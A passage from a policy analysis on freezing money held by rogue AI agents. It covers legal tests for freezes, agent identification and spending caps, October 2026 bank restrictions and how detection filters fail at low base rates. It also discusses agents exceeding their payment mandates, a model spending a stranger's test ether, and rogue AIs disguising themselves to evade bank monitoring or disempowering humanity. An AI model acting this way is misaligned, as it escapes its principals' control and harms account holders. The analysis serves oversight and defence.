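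American sanctions law has different obstacles. The president must declare an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States, and powers invoked for one threat can't be used for another. An AI that escaped from a Californian laboratory and was running on servers in Texas might not count as a foreign threat. The property must also involve some interest of a foreign country or foreign national. Courts read this broadly, and in KindHearts it was enough that the charity's president was a foreign national, but an AI has no nationality. The sanctions on Tornado Cash, a program for hiding where cryptocurrency came from, raised a related problem about software that nobody owns.

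A freezing injunction requires a claimant, and an AI that pays its bills may owe nobody anything. The AI's developer might sue for the money, arguing that its software earned it, but that would be a new kind of claim.

Existing law might catch many rogue AIs through the false names or forged documents they used to open accounts. This is a good reason not to rush to create a new legal category. But existing law wouldn't help if the AI paid a real person to open the account, or if it took over an account that a legitimate agent had been using.

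If legislators did want to fill the gap, KindHearts points to a model. Carr noted that under the US law on foreign intelligence surveillance, investigators still need probable cause, but they need it to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The level of suspicion stays the same and only the thing they must suspect changes. A law on rogue AI could similarly require probable cause to believe three things:

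- An AI system is directing the payments.
- No principal authorised what it is doing.
- Neither its developer nor its operator can stop it.

Investigators would find it much harder to show a lack of authority or a lack of control than to show that an AI was involved, because they would have to prove a negative. They might have to ask the developer whether it had lost control of a model, and they would need an honest answer. They might also contact the account holder and get no reply, but that alone would be weak evidence, since the holder could be ill, travelling or wary of a message that looks like a scam.

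A vaguer law that allowed a freeze on "suspicion of AI control" would be easier to use, but American courts can strike down a law if ordinary people have to guess what it means, partly because vague laws invite arbitrary enforcement. Under such a law, companies couldn't tell how much they could safely delegate to an agent. Carr held that requiring probable cause kept the sanctions power from being vague in all its uses, but the requirement does this only if the law also defines what officials must have probable cause to believe.

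### Who could contest the freeze

A court tests evidence best when someone argues against it. If a rogue AI did control the money, there might be nobody to challenge the evidence. The Act allows a "person" affected by an account freezing order to ask the court to lift it, but nobody has established that an AI could apply in its own name.

Other people might come forward to claim the money, such as a company owed for servers it had rented to the AI, workers the AI had hired, or customers who had paid in advance. They wouldn't necessarily know who controlled the account. The AI might also act through a company, which is a legal person and can hire a lawyer. So a claimant's appearance wouldn't prove that no AI was involved.

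If nobody claims frozen funds, that does not prove an AI controlled them. Owners may stay away for other reasons, such as a lawyer costing more than the balance, a notice going to an old address, or an unrelated secret they want to protect. In US civil forfeiture cases, the government can generally win by default if nobody claims the property. That works tolerably well where there is separate evidence of a theft, as there was in the SafeMoon case. Where the only allegation is AI control, a default would transfer the money to the state without anyone having tested the allegation. A court could reduce that danger by appointing a lawyer to argue against the freeze, as courts sometimes do when one side of a case is missing. For a small account, the lawyer's fee might exceed the balance, so a short hold that expires on its own would be more practical.

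### Whether notice would let the money escape

An obvious objection is that a warning would defeat the freeze. The presidential order behind the KindHearts case requires no prior notice because its targets can transfer funds instantly. The same concern applies to AI agents, which can move money at least as fast as a charity's treasurer.

But officials can present evidence to a judge before notifying the owner. Warrants work that way, and so can account freezing orders. This addresses most of the worry about tipping off the AI, though preparing an application still takes time. Carr pointed out that investigators accept similar delays when they apply for wiretaps, in cases that are often more urgent than a suspected misuse of charitable donations.

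When a case can't wait even for a judge, the usual answer is to freeze first and hold a prompt hearing afterwards. The Supreme Court has tied this to how easily the property could be moved out of reach. In 1974 it let Puerto Rico seize a yacht without warning, because the owner could have sailed it away. In 1993 it required notice and a hearing before the government seized a house, unless there was an emergency, because a house can't be moved. Money in an account is more like the yacht, since it can be transferred quickly.

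Carr was willing to allow emergency freezes before a judge's review, but only with evidence of an emergency. The government had to show reasonable grounds to fear that KindHearts was about to dispose of its assets unlawfully. It had not done so, and it had already found time for a preliminary investigation. By the same reasoning, the speed at which AI agents can move money would not be enough to justify an emergency freeze. A freeze would probably be justified if an operator reported losing control of a particular agent and there were signs that the agent had then begun emptying an account. Courts also consider how serious the suspected offence is, which would help the government if it had real evidence that an AI was spreading.

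The law is less strict about brief checks that apply to everyone. American police may stop every car at a sobriety checkpoint without suspecting any particular driver, and stops averaged 25 seconds at one checkpoint that the Supreme Court upheld. Carr refused to treat the freeze on KindHearts like a checkpoint stop, because OFAC had picked out one organisation and faced no built-in limits. A short delay on every large payment to a new recipient would be more like a checkpoint. It would give a bank time to investigate without accusing any customer of being an AI, but it would also slow down many innocent payments.

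The weak point of freezing first is that the promised hearing may not come promptly. A business that can't pay its staff needs an answer within days, but KindHearts waited more than a year for OFAC even to acknowledge its letter. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that people whose cars the police had seized for forfeiture were entitled to a timely forfeiture hearing, but not to a separate, earlier one about whether the police could keep the cars in the meantime.

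The British waiting period is long, but it protects customers when officials refuse consent and then do nothing more. The period ends, the bank may treat itself as having consent, and the customer doesn't have to sue anyone. An emergency freeze on suspicion of AI control could work the same way but lapse much sooner, for example after three days, unless officials had persuaded a judge that there was probable cause. Supporters of requiring proof before a freeze have to accept that some rogue-controlled money would escape this way, because a deadline protects innocent owners only if the freeze ends when officials miss it.

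## The case for identifying and limiting agents instead of freezing them

A bank has to choose between freezing early and waiting for proof because it can't see whom, if anyone, an AI agent is acting for. One senior bank official told Axios that banks have trouble telling agents that customers authorised from agents that have gone rogue, according to Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026). Supporters of a third approach would have agents identify themselves and their principals, and have banks limit what each agent could spend. Banks would still freeze the funds of agents that nobody can trace to a principal, because milder measures can leave a rogue AI with its money.

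Some people who want strong emergency powers also support parts of this approach. Denton suggested registering agents' wallets and capping their spending, and Allen and colleagues also suggested caps. The two sides disagree mostly about what to do when an agent with an identifiable principal makes a strange payment. Supporters of early freezes might freeze the whole account, while supporters of identification would stop only that payment and ask the principal about it.

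### Know Your Agent

Banks already have to establish who their customers are. Know Your Agent extends those checks to software that acts for a customer. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, divides it into five checks:

1. **Identity:** which agent this is, who operates it, and which legal person ultimately stands behind it.
2. **Capability:** what the agent can do, which model and tools it uses, and within what operating limits.
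3. **Authority:** which accounts, wallets and keys the agent may use, and how much it may spend.
4. **Provenance:** what evidence connects a particular action with the principal's instruction, the version of the model and the data it used.
5. **Recourse:** who can pause the agent, revoke its access, dispute a payment or put things right.

Gong stresses the difference between capability and authority. The furniture maker's purchasing agent might be able to send money anywhere in the world, but it may have its principal's permission to pay only timber merchants. A bank that checked only capability would learn what the agent could do in the worst case, but not whether a given payment was allowed.

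Authority and provenance records would help an investigator find out whether anyone authorised a payment, and recourse records would give them someone to call. But a name on a form doesn't prove that the person can stop the agent. A bank could test this by asking the principal to pause the agent for a minute and checking that its payments stopped.

The checks also have to continue after a bank approves an agent. An agent can switch to a new model or new tools while keeping its name and its spending limit, so the system a bank approved in March may behave differently in June.

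To document provenance, Gong proposes an "evidence envelope", a file that links each payment to the mandate, budget, recipient, quoted price and receipt. In one example, an agent monitoring a volatile investment needs current prices. It asks an approved data provider for a quote, confirms that the fee is under its cap, pays in a stablecoin and attaches the receipt to its risk report. An auditor could then see why the agent bought the data and who authorized the purchase, whereas an ordinary bank statement would show only the amount and recipient. There is no common format for these files yet.

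### Spending limits

Gong wants the strictest limits enforced as close to the money as possible, so that they still work if the rest of the agent's software misbehaves. These limits, which software can check mechanically, include spending caps, time limits, lists of approved recipients and a way to revoke access in an emergency. Deciding whether a supplier is a sensible choice takes more judgement, and Gong would leave that to separate rules and, in doubtful cases, to a person.

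Human involvement would depend on the risk. An agent could make a small payment to an approved data provider by itself. A person would review new recipients, unusual amounts and changes in the agent's permissions, and a severe anomaly would suspend the agent's authority. Gong would also have people review some decisions in which the agent seems very confident in an ambiguous situation, because an attacker can manipulate an agent into appearing certain.

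A bank can apply a cap without first deciding whether an agent is rogue. If an agent's only access to money is a credential with a $200 weekly limit, a rogue AI that takes over the agent can spend at most $200 a week until somebody notices. A wrongly suspected customer loses very little. But if banks set caps so low that agents become useless, customers may go back to sharing their passwords.

### Approved channels in late 2026

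Agents aren't automatically identifiable to the businesses they deal with. Meta's personal agent, Muse, launched in September 2026, operates a web browser on the user's behalf. Its activity would appear to websites as the user's own, according to a Meta engineering post cited in Search Engine Journal's *Meta Published 2 Documents About Muse And Only One Mentions Attacks* (2026). Only 23% of merchants can clearly identify AI-driven traffic, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra’s Poppy Lets Customers Set Limits for AI Agents*.

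When several large US banks stopped outside agents from logging in that October, they still allowed more limited forms of access. JPMorgan lets customers share balances through data-sharing companies such as Plaid, but agents can't pay bills or move money that way, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026). Citigroup has a similar read-only arrangement. Read-only access keeps an agent from stealing money directly, but only by blocking all its payments, including legitimate ones to suppliers.

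The brokerage Charles Schwab has gone further. In October it was planning to let agents retrieve balances and do research, but not move money, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. International Business Times UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* points out that the limits would come from the permissions Schwab set, since MCP doesn't make a connection read-only. Schwab has since begun a pilot with some clients who use Anthropic's Claude. It says in *Schwab Announces Platform Enhancements Including MCP Server* (2026) that clients with a suitable account can also place trades through their AI, as long as they stay "in-the-loop". These trades can lose money but don't send it to a stranger.

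Meta and Sierra, a company that makes customer-service AI, have developed a more general way for agents to announce themselves, called the Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy. According to The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol*, an agent can begin as a guest on a company's website, which may be enough to ask about a returns policy. If it needs the customer's account, the customer can sign in on the company's own page and choose whether the agent may only read information or also make changes. Poppy uses OAuth, a common standard for giving software limited access without handing over a password. In October, Meta and Sierra mentioned payments only as a possible extension.

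Poppy seems to have spread quickly. The analytics company Fullstory reports in *Agent Identification Is a Stopgap. Agent Experience Is the Work* that version 1.0 came out on 13 November, that it is on for every Muse user and that Shopify has enabled it for all its merchants. If so, many shops can now recognise Muse. A bank gains nothing from this until it supports Poppy or something similar.

David Sacks, a technology investor who has served as the White House's AI adviser, made the political case for such channels after the reports about agents in bank accounts. According to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, he argued that most of the activity came from customers who had shared their passwords with an agent. Sharing a password might break a bank's terms, but he saw a "world of difference" between that and a rogue agent's intrusion. He wanted banks to support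 agents that act on a user's instructions. The Blaze (2026) quotes his example, American Express. He described it as an authorised connection in Muse that lets users "grant, limit, and revoke access", though this description comes from Sacks alone. He called read-only access a sensible interim step and urged caution about giving agents full access with a customer's password.

Sacks is right that the customer's permission matters more than whether software is involved, but a bank that sees only a login with a shared password can't tell whether the customer gave permission. His argument is therefore a better reason to build separate channels for agents than to let them in through the customer's login page. Fong (2026), in *Rogue AI agents in bank accounts spark Wall Street security crackdown*, draws the same conclusion and expects banks to keep treating outside agents as threats until revocable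 permissions replace shared passwords.

Someone also has to pay when an authorized agent makes a mistake. Bank of America is writing liability rules with agent developers, according to PYMNTS.

### One payment, from mandate to confirmation

A bank can hold a single suspicious payment only if it knows what the customer asked for. On 13 October 2026, American Express published Intent Intelligence, a framework for recording this. It had no live integrations at that point, according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked for* (2026). Visa and Mastercard are building their own tools. Mao and colleagues found that another proposal, the Agent Payments Protocol, had no widely adopted implementation in early 2026. The payment below therefore follows a published design, with Gong's rules for human review added.

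Suppose the furniture maker's owner wants oak boards from her usual timber merchant by Friday, for at most $2,000. The first steps follow the framework as The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework* describes it:

1. The agent's software records the merchant, the maximum price and any other conditions. The owner proves her identity and approves them.
2. The system creates an identification number for this mandate and a token, a piece of data that represents its main limits.
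3. The agent uses the token to obtain a payment credential, which replaces the owner's card number and works only within the limits she approved.

The conditions can be elaborate. A customer could set an expiry date, or tell an agent to buy travel insurance only after booking the flights, according to etailment's *American Express* (2026).

Now suppose the merchant has run out of oak. The agent finds some at another merchant for $2,600 and tries to pay. The card issuer compares the request with the mandate and finds that neither the merchant nor the price matches. American Express intends this comparison to help with fraud prevention and authorisation, and Gong would refer payments to a new recipient or for an unusual amount to a person. So the issuer holds this payment and contacts the owner on a phone number it already has, not one the agent supplied.

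If the customer wants the timber, she approves a new mandate and the payment goes through. If she doesn't want it, or doesn't answer within a day, the payment lapses. If she has never heard of the order, the issuer revokes the agent's credential and checks its other payments. At worst, an innocent customer who doesn't answer in time gets her timber late. In the meantime she can still pay her staff and rent, which she couldn't do if the whole account were frozen.

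The owner's answer is also better evidence about the agent than the payment itself. But an owner who gets twenty requests a day may start approving them without reading them, which would make the answers unreliable.

### When a missing label becomes grounds for suspicion

Once many agents identify themselves, those that don't may look suspicious. Fingerprint's bot-detection software already classifies Meta's Muse agent as a "bad" bot because it doesn't declare its identity, according to the company's *How to Detect Meta's Muse AI Agent Traffic*. Fingerprint says this label doesn't in itself indicate malicious activity, but a bank employee who sees only the word "bad" may not know that.

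Large companies can get labels for their agents most easily. American Express plans to let only verified agents transact on its network, and is offering its tools to "select developers". A two-person software company may struggle to pass a verification process built for firms like Meta. People who run open-source agents such as OpenClaw on their own computers choose the model and settings themselves, so there may be no company that can vouch for the agent.

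Other people want to keep their identity private. Muse can pay with Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. *What to know about Link* (Samler, 2026) reports that users have to verify their identity with a Social Security number or driver's licence to sign up. Someone who refuses because she fears a data breach could look just like an agent with no principal. Banks might refuse all such customers, as they have sometimes dropped small customers who cost too much to check.

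A bank could reduce this burden by letting customers register their own agents. It already knows who the customer is, so it could give her agent a credential with a spending cap without telling shops her name. The bank could give an unregistered agent a low cap, perhaps $50 a day, instead of freezing its funds. That would be fairer to innocent users, but a rogue AI could also spend $50 a day.

### What a label can't prove

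A label can show where an agent came from, but not whether it will behave well. The OpenAI model that spent a stranger's test ether would have passed an identity check, since OpenAI was both its developer and its operator. A label would only have helped the wallet's owner find out whom to complain to. The model exceeded its authority, so a rule that stopped it from using any wallet outside its mandate might have prevented the spending.

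Some labels don't even prove that an agent exists. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for public registries of agents on the Ethereum network. Gong cites research finding that many registered entries are placeholders with no active agent behind them.

Mandates can also be too vague to check. According to ABC Money, American Express plans to protect customers from charges caused by a registered agent's mistakes, but under its terms, claims may fail if the customer's wishes were subjective, as with "best" or "really nice". A bank has the same difficulty if a customer tells her agent to "invest this wisely", because almost any payment to a broker could fall within that mandate.

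Stolen credentials are a more serious problem, because a thief's payments can stay within every limit. Musat (2026) explains in *American Express's ACE Developer Kit* that American Express would treat a payment by a compromised agent as fraud rather than agent error. That helps settle who pays, but the issuer still has to notice the theft. Caps also limit each credential separately. A rogue AI that stole 500 credentials, each with a weekly cap of $200, could spend up to $100,000 a week without exceeding any cap. To catch it, banks would have to notice that hundreds of unrelated customers' agents had started paying the same recipients.

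A capable rogue AI could also avoid the system by using service providers that ignore the rules, privately owned computers, or people paid to open accounts, as Pearson notes in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*. Pearson concedes that registration would mostly catch "the agent that was mostly law-abiding to begin with". This is a strong objection, because the agents registration would miss are the ones that worry people most.

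Pearson's answer draws on Shruti Rajagopalan of the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, who compares an unregistered agent to a ship without a nationality. Authorities could presume that such an agent was unlawful, and every company that followed the rules could refuse to deal with it. Each company that joined would make it harder to operate outside the system. The system could be useful without stopping every rogue AI, just as identity checks at banks are useful without stopping all money laundering. A mistaken refusal also does less harm than a mistaken freeze, because an innocent user with an unregistered agent can try another company.

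### AI-held money that would be lawful

So far the third approach has assumed that every legitimate agent has a principal. Pearson also considers "untethered" agents, whose actions nobody can trace to a legally accountable person or institution. An agent can become untethered without escaping from anyone, for example if its owner dies or if it is the last in a long chain of agents creating other agents. AI agents can't legally own assets today, but Pearson asks, as an "exploratory test" and not a recommendation, whether untethered ones should be allowed or even required to. President Javier Milei of Argentina has proposed letting AI agents own and manage their own corporations.

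The main argument is that an agent with money has something to lose, because a court could fine it or use its assets to compensate people it had harmed. This would work only if the agent valued money, courts could seize its funds, and it had a lasting identity that it couldn't easily abandon.

Pearson describes a proposal by Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib for creating such an identity. An authority would issue a digital certificate for an "algorithmic corporation", and whoever held the matching private key could act as that corporation. The design assumes a human owner, so it would need to change for an untethered agent. The agent might also run several corporations, or share its key so that nobody could tell who had signed.

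Salib and Goldstein make a broader argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. As Pearson summarises it, an AI with its own goals but no rights can't pursue those goals lawfully, and it knows that people will want to shut it down if they catch it acting illegally. Its best strategy may then be to disempower or destroy humanity. A right to own property would give it a lawful way to pursue its goals instead.

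If governments accepted this argument, they would have to change what counts as a wrongful freeze. An untethered agent that registered, paid its bills and obeyed the law would still be rogue in the sense that no principal authorised its aims and nobody controlled it. But it would own its money lawfully, so freezing the money merely because an uncontrolled AI held it would be wrongful. The authority would have to cite something the agent had done or its failure to register. Freezing a law-abiding agent's money would also weaken the incentive to obey the law, since the agent could lose everything either way.

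Pearson thinks an agent should have to put up capital before it can register, so unless someone lends it the money, it must already have earned some before registering. If banks froze all unregistered AI money as soon as they found it, they would also freeze the money of agents that were trying to register. A government that wanted these agents to register might have to promise not to freeze money they declared, at least if they had earned it honestly.

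Pearson doubts that the threat of losing money would deter a badly misaligned AI, and worries that a system relying on that threat would give the most power to the agents that care most about money. Fines also deter an agent only up to the value of the assets a court can seize, so an agent with $500 has little reason to avoid causing $5 million in damage.

The size of a freeze also affects whether an agent cooperates. Pearson notes that an agent without money can't buy computing power, so a threat to take all its money amounts to a threat to shut it down, and an agent facing shutdown has no reason left to cooperate. If AIs could lawfully own property, a court might therefore freeze only enough to cover the alleged harm and let the agent keep paying for the computers it runs on. British courts can already make a similar allowance for people's living expenses. But letting an agent pay for its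 computers would also keep it running if it were dangerous.

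## Can a rogue AI's account be told from a legitimate agent's?

Identification schemes help a bank only with the agents that take part in them. For every other account, the bank has to judge from logins and payments, and the case for freezing early depends on how good that judgement is. A bank can sometimes detect that software is operating an account, and it can ask the customer whether she allowed it. But it has very little evidence of whether the software is still doing what she wanted, which is the most important question for finding a rogue AI.

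### Three separate questions

A bank that suspects an account would have to establish whether software is operating it, whether the customer authorised that software, and whether the software is acting within that authority.

Evidence that software is operating an account is mostly technical, such as how a session moves through the bank's website. *AI Agents Are in Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, a 2026 commentary in Digital Transactions, points out that banks built their fraud controls on the assumption that a human is behind every session. An agent that logs in with the customer's password leaves no separate audit trail, and The National Law Review concludes that the bank's systems can't tell it from the customer. A banking source told Reuters, however, that banks typically spot and block transactions by agents using customers' credentials (Gulf News). Both accounts may be partly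 right, because a bank can count only the agents it detects.

The best evidence of authorisation comes from the customer, who can say whether she gave an agent her password. The legal meaning of authorisation is less helpful, because a transfer could count as authorised even if the customer never wanted it. The US Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits how much consumers can lose through unauthorised transfers, but the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, warns that this limit may not apply when agents are involved, since the customer has handed over her payment credentials. Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* goes further, calling it highly unlikely that such a customer would get her money back.

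An investigator needs to know what the customer asked for to tell whether an agent is within its authority. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* describes a hypothetical user who tells an agent to buy something with a credit card that has no credit left. The agent finds money in the user's bank account and moves it to complete the purchase, although nobody said it could use that account. To the bank, this would look like an ordinary transfer of the customer's own money.

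Even proof that an agent had exceeded its authority wouldn't establish that it was rogue, because a bank statement doesn't show whether anyone could still stop the agent.

Some patterns that sound suspicious fit legitimate agents just as well. An agent that trades cryptocurrency will be active at 4 a.m. because those markets never close. A payroll program can pay 400 people in a few seconds. Spending on computing also fits both kinds of agent, since a rogue AI would need servers to copy itself and every AI agent runs on computers that somebody pays for. A small software company's agent might rent fifty servers for an afternoon to test a product.

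Companies already offer accounts for AI agents. The brokerage Robinhood's "agentic accounts" keep the agent's money separate, limit what it can do and include a kill switch, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. Fast trading at odd hours would be normal in such an account.

### What the banks did in October 2026

Several large American financial institutions faced these questions in October 2026, a few weeks after Meta launched Muse. They took different measures, according to The National Law Review, International Business Times UK and IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*.

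| Institution | Outside agents using a customer's login | What it still allowed or was planning |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocked | Reading balances through approved data-sharing companies |
| Charles Schwab | Blocked | A controlled connection for balances and research |
| Citigroup | Blocked | Limited read-only access through certain providers |
| Morgan Stanley | Blocked | No details reported |
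| Bank of America | Restricted | A system in which a human authorises money leaving an account |
| Wells Fargo | No general block | Use of agents at the customer's own risk |

These were all access blocks or changes to contract terms, not freezes, so the October events provide no direct evidence about the harm a freeze would do.

JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, explained the bank's policy on an earnings call on 13 October. "You don't want rogue agents, and there could be thousands of them," he said (Pan, 2026, *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk*). He also told customers that giving an agent access involved a "liability transfer", meaning that they would bear the risk.

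The National Law Review describes new terms, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, under which a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does. The 18 March version of JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026) already contains much the same rule. The bank may treat an agent's instructions as the customer's own, has no duty to investigate whether they are valid, and doesn't automatically check whether an agent's actions are appropriate. The customer is responsible even if the agent exceeds its authority. The bank can also cut off an agent at any time without notice.

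Wells Fargo's new terms, in force from 24 November, have a similar effect. Requests made through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you", according to Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), though the bank reserves the right to block certain tools. In November, Citi (2026) added a section to its user agreement that cautions customers against using outside agents and makes them responsible for what those agents do. Bank of America's *Full Terms* for data sharing allow it to restrict an outside company's access to a customer's data at any time and without notice, but this rule isn't specific to AI.

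These contracts help settle who pays for a mistake, but they don't help a bank identify a rogue AI. If one took over a customer's agent and used her login, JPMorgan's terms, read literally, would let the bank treat the AI's instructions as hers. The same agreement also lets the bank delay a transfer or place a hold on an account during an internal review, for example for fraud. The bank could probably do this to an account it suspected a rogue AI controlled, without any new rule about AI.

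### What the banks had actually seen

On 22 October, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that banks had found unapproved agents in customers' accounts, that some seemed to be acting independently of their users' instructions, and that some had contacted bank call centres. A call to a bank isn't necessarily a sign of independence, since a customer might have told her agent to get a fee refunded.

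The senior official told Axios that banks struggle to tell authorised agents from rogue ones and, according to Mother Jones, also said that banks have difficulty telling one agent from another. If a bank can't tell which company's agent is in an account, it doesn't know which developer to call. TechRadar's *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts* adds that banks were worried about agents that customers had set to work, not about an AI that breaks in on its own.

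Morgan Stanley blocked outside agents but said it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". Its statement may not contradict Axios's sources, because people use "rogue" in different ways. Pan defines a rogue agent as one that goes beyond the limits its user or developer intended while pursuing the goal it was given. The agent in the credit-card example would be rogue in that sense, but its user could still stop it. None of the accounts of October's events identifies an AI that had escaped everyone's control.

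There were also no confirmed cases of customers losing money, according to Gulf News, which drew on the Reuters and Axios reports. IBTimes UK concludes that those reports describe a risk but don't prove widespread unauthorised transfers.

Schwab provided the only public count. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the company was blocking attempts by major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week (International Business Times UK). Digital Trends' *US banks want to block AI agents from moving your money* took this to mean ten to twenty attempts a week, while PYMNTS wrote of "dozens". Either number is very small for a company that holds $13.3 trillion in client assets. Wurster said this was because few people use agents this way in their finances, according to Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps*. He may be right, but Schwab could count only the attempts it noticed.

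TechRadar reports that some banks were preparing to go beyond access blocks by quickly shutting down customer accounts after unwanted access and restoring them afterwards. If that stopped customers from using their money, it would have the same effect as a freeze.

### The commercial reasons for blocking agents

Banks would have had a reason to block outside agents even if every agent had behaved perfectly. Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment company Apollo, warned in September of an "agentic bank run", in which assistants keep moving their users' cash to wherever it earns most. American checking accounts paid about 0.1% on average, while some online accounts paid between 3.3% and 5%. Banks use these low-interest checking deposits to fund loans, and The National Law Review cited an estimate that such a run could cost them $47 billion a year.

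JPMorgan and Schwab were also building their own AI tools while they shut out other companies' tools. An agent that moves $10,000 to a better savings account elsewhere does what its user wants, but the bank loses the deposit. If banks can label agents suspicious without outside scrutiny, they may be tempted to apply the label to agents that cost them money.

Fear of losing deposits probably doesn't fully explain the blocks. Shared passwords are a security problem because they can defeat the extra login checks that banks use against thieves, and The National Law Review reports that regulators privately welcomed the restrictions. Bankers also disagree about the threat to deposits. Charlie Scharf, the chief executive of Wells Fargo, called it "completely overdone", since customers can already move their money online very quickly (Pan). His bank was the one that chose not to impose a general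 block, which would fit with fear of losing deposits having influenced the others, but one bank's choice is weak evidence of their motives. The blocks are also weak evidence that banks had found many dangerous agents.

### The arithmetic of looking for something rare

Even if a bank developed a good filter for rogue AIs, the filter could be wrong about nearly every account it flagged. The numbers in the following example are all assumed, since nobody has measured the real ones.

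Suppose AI agents run 10 million accounts, and rogue AIs control 100 of them. A filter that catches 99% of the rogue accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 99 rogue accounts and about 100,000 legitimate ones. Only about one in a thousand flagged accounts would be rogue, a precision of about 0.1%.

The general formula is:

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here *b* is the base rate (0.00001 in the example), *d* is the share of rogue accounts the filter detects (0.99), and *f* is the share of legitimate accounts it wrongly flags (0.01). The next table changes one of these assumptions at a time.

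| Assumption changed | Rogue accounts flagged | Legitimate accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | About 100,000 | 0.1% |
| The filter catches every rogue | 100 | About 100,000 | 0.1% |
| There are 10,000 rogues instead of 100 | 9,900 | About 100,000 | 9% |
| The filter wrongly flags 0.1% instead of 1% | 99 | About 10,000 | 1% |
| The filter wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 | 99 | About 100 | 50% |
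| The bank screens 100 million accounts of all kinds | 99 | About 1 million | 0.01% |

Catching the last rogue account barely improves precision. Reducing false flags improves it much more, but for even half of the flagged accounts to be rogue, the filter could wrongly flag only 1 in 100,000 legitimate accounts. In the last row, the bank can't tell which accounts are run by software, so it also has to screen its human customers, who produce most of the false flags.

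A flag from the filter in the first row raises the chance that an account is rogue from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. That is a good reason to look at flagged accounts before any others. Whether a flag could ever justify a freeze also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

A second check would help if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. Suppose the bank ran another filter, just as accurate, on the flagged accounts. About 98 rogues and 1,000 legitimate accounts would remain, which raises precision to 9%. A third filter like this would raise it to about 90%. But three filters based on payment patterns would tend to make the same mistakes, because a company that pays suppliers at night may also pay them quickly and spend heavily on servers. Calling the customer would add more, since her answer doesn't depend on the payment pattern.

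It would also be hard to show that a filter was this accurate. To be 95% confident that it wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 100,000 legitimate accounts, a bank would have to test it on about 300,000 accounts known to be legitimate and get no flags. To measure how many rogues it catches, the bank would need confirmed rogue accounts, and none are publicly known. The bank could simulate them, but that would test the filter against the bank's own idea of how a rogue AI behaves.

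### How accurate money-laundering alerts are

Banks already screen customers this way for money laundering. Software flags unusual transactions, employees review the alerts, and the bank sends the authorities a report on anything that still looks suspicious. People often say that 90–95% of the alerts are false. The figure seems to go back to a 2010 paper by the consultancy PwC, *From Source to Surveillance*, which gave it as a typical range, not as the result of a survey that others could check.

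The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large American banks, later collected counts from 19 institutions for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). The banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. That fits the older estimate, although one report can cover several alerts. At the median bank that kept track, 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. In Europe, the police agency Europol found in *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) that authorities investigated only about 10% of reports further.

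These figures show that banks dismiss most alerts after reviewing them and seldom learn whether the rest were correct. They don't measure how many of the customers were innocent. A bank employee may dismiss an alert about a real launderer, a report isn't proof of a crime, and the police may use a report without contacting the bank. The trade group also had an interest in showing that the rules were burdensome.

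The comparison with money laundering is only an analogy, but it isn't encouraging. Money laundering is far more common than AI escape is likely to be, and banks have decades of convictions to learn from, while a filter for rogue AIs would start with no confirmed cases. The most useful lesson may be that a money-laundering alert ordinarily leads first to a review by an employee, so a false alert may take up half an hour of the bank's time without affecting the customer.

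### Finding out who is responsible

Governments might also struggle to tell a rogue AI from other culprits. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND researchers ran four times, in which participants played senior US national security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else, so they stressed the need to find out quickly who was responsible. Many also thought that existing capabilities were inadequate for such an attack, and that a rogue AI, if responsible, might have spread too far for any effective response.

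The exercise shows how much people's decisions can depend on attribution. It can't measure how accurate attribution would be in a real attack, because the organisers wrote the scenario. The scenario also wasn't about bank accounts, but a bank could face a similar list of suspects. Payments from a newly opened account to a dozen server companies might come from a criminal gang, a foreign intelligence service, a start-up or a rogue AI.

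Knowing which matters most when there is no sign of a crime, and in those cases the bank also has the least evidence.

Smith and colleagues report that participants wanted rapid AI and cyber analysis, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan before any crisis. For banks, rapid analysis might mean being able to ask AI developers at any hour whether one of their systems was missing, though this would help only if the developer had noticed the loss.

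### Who the mistakes would fall on

A capable rogue AI would have a strong reason to look like an ordinary customer, while honest users have no such reason and most wouldn't know what a bank considers suspicious. Honest activity can therefore look suspicious, as when a night-shift nurse's agent pays her bills at 4 a.m. or a two-person company suddenly rents fifty servers.

A filter that does well in tests might therefore do badly against the systems it was built to find. If disguise reduced the share of rogue accounts caught from 99% to 10%, the filter in the example would flag 10 rogue accounts and the same 100,000 legitimate ones. The bank might not notice, since the number of alerts would barely fall.

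## Evidence from bank de-risking and sanctions overcompliance

Very few accounts could qualify under a law that let banks freeze money only on suspicion that a rogue AI controls it. But a bank that fears punishment for missing one may turn away far more customers than the law requires. No such law exists yet, so the nearest evidence comes from rules against money laundering and sanctions evasion, which have led banks to de-risk and overcomply. De-risking means dropping or refusing whole classes of customers instead of judging each one's risk. Overcompliance means refusing dealings that sanctions law permits, for fear of breaking it.

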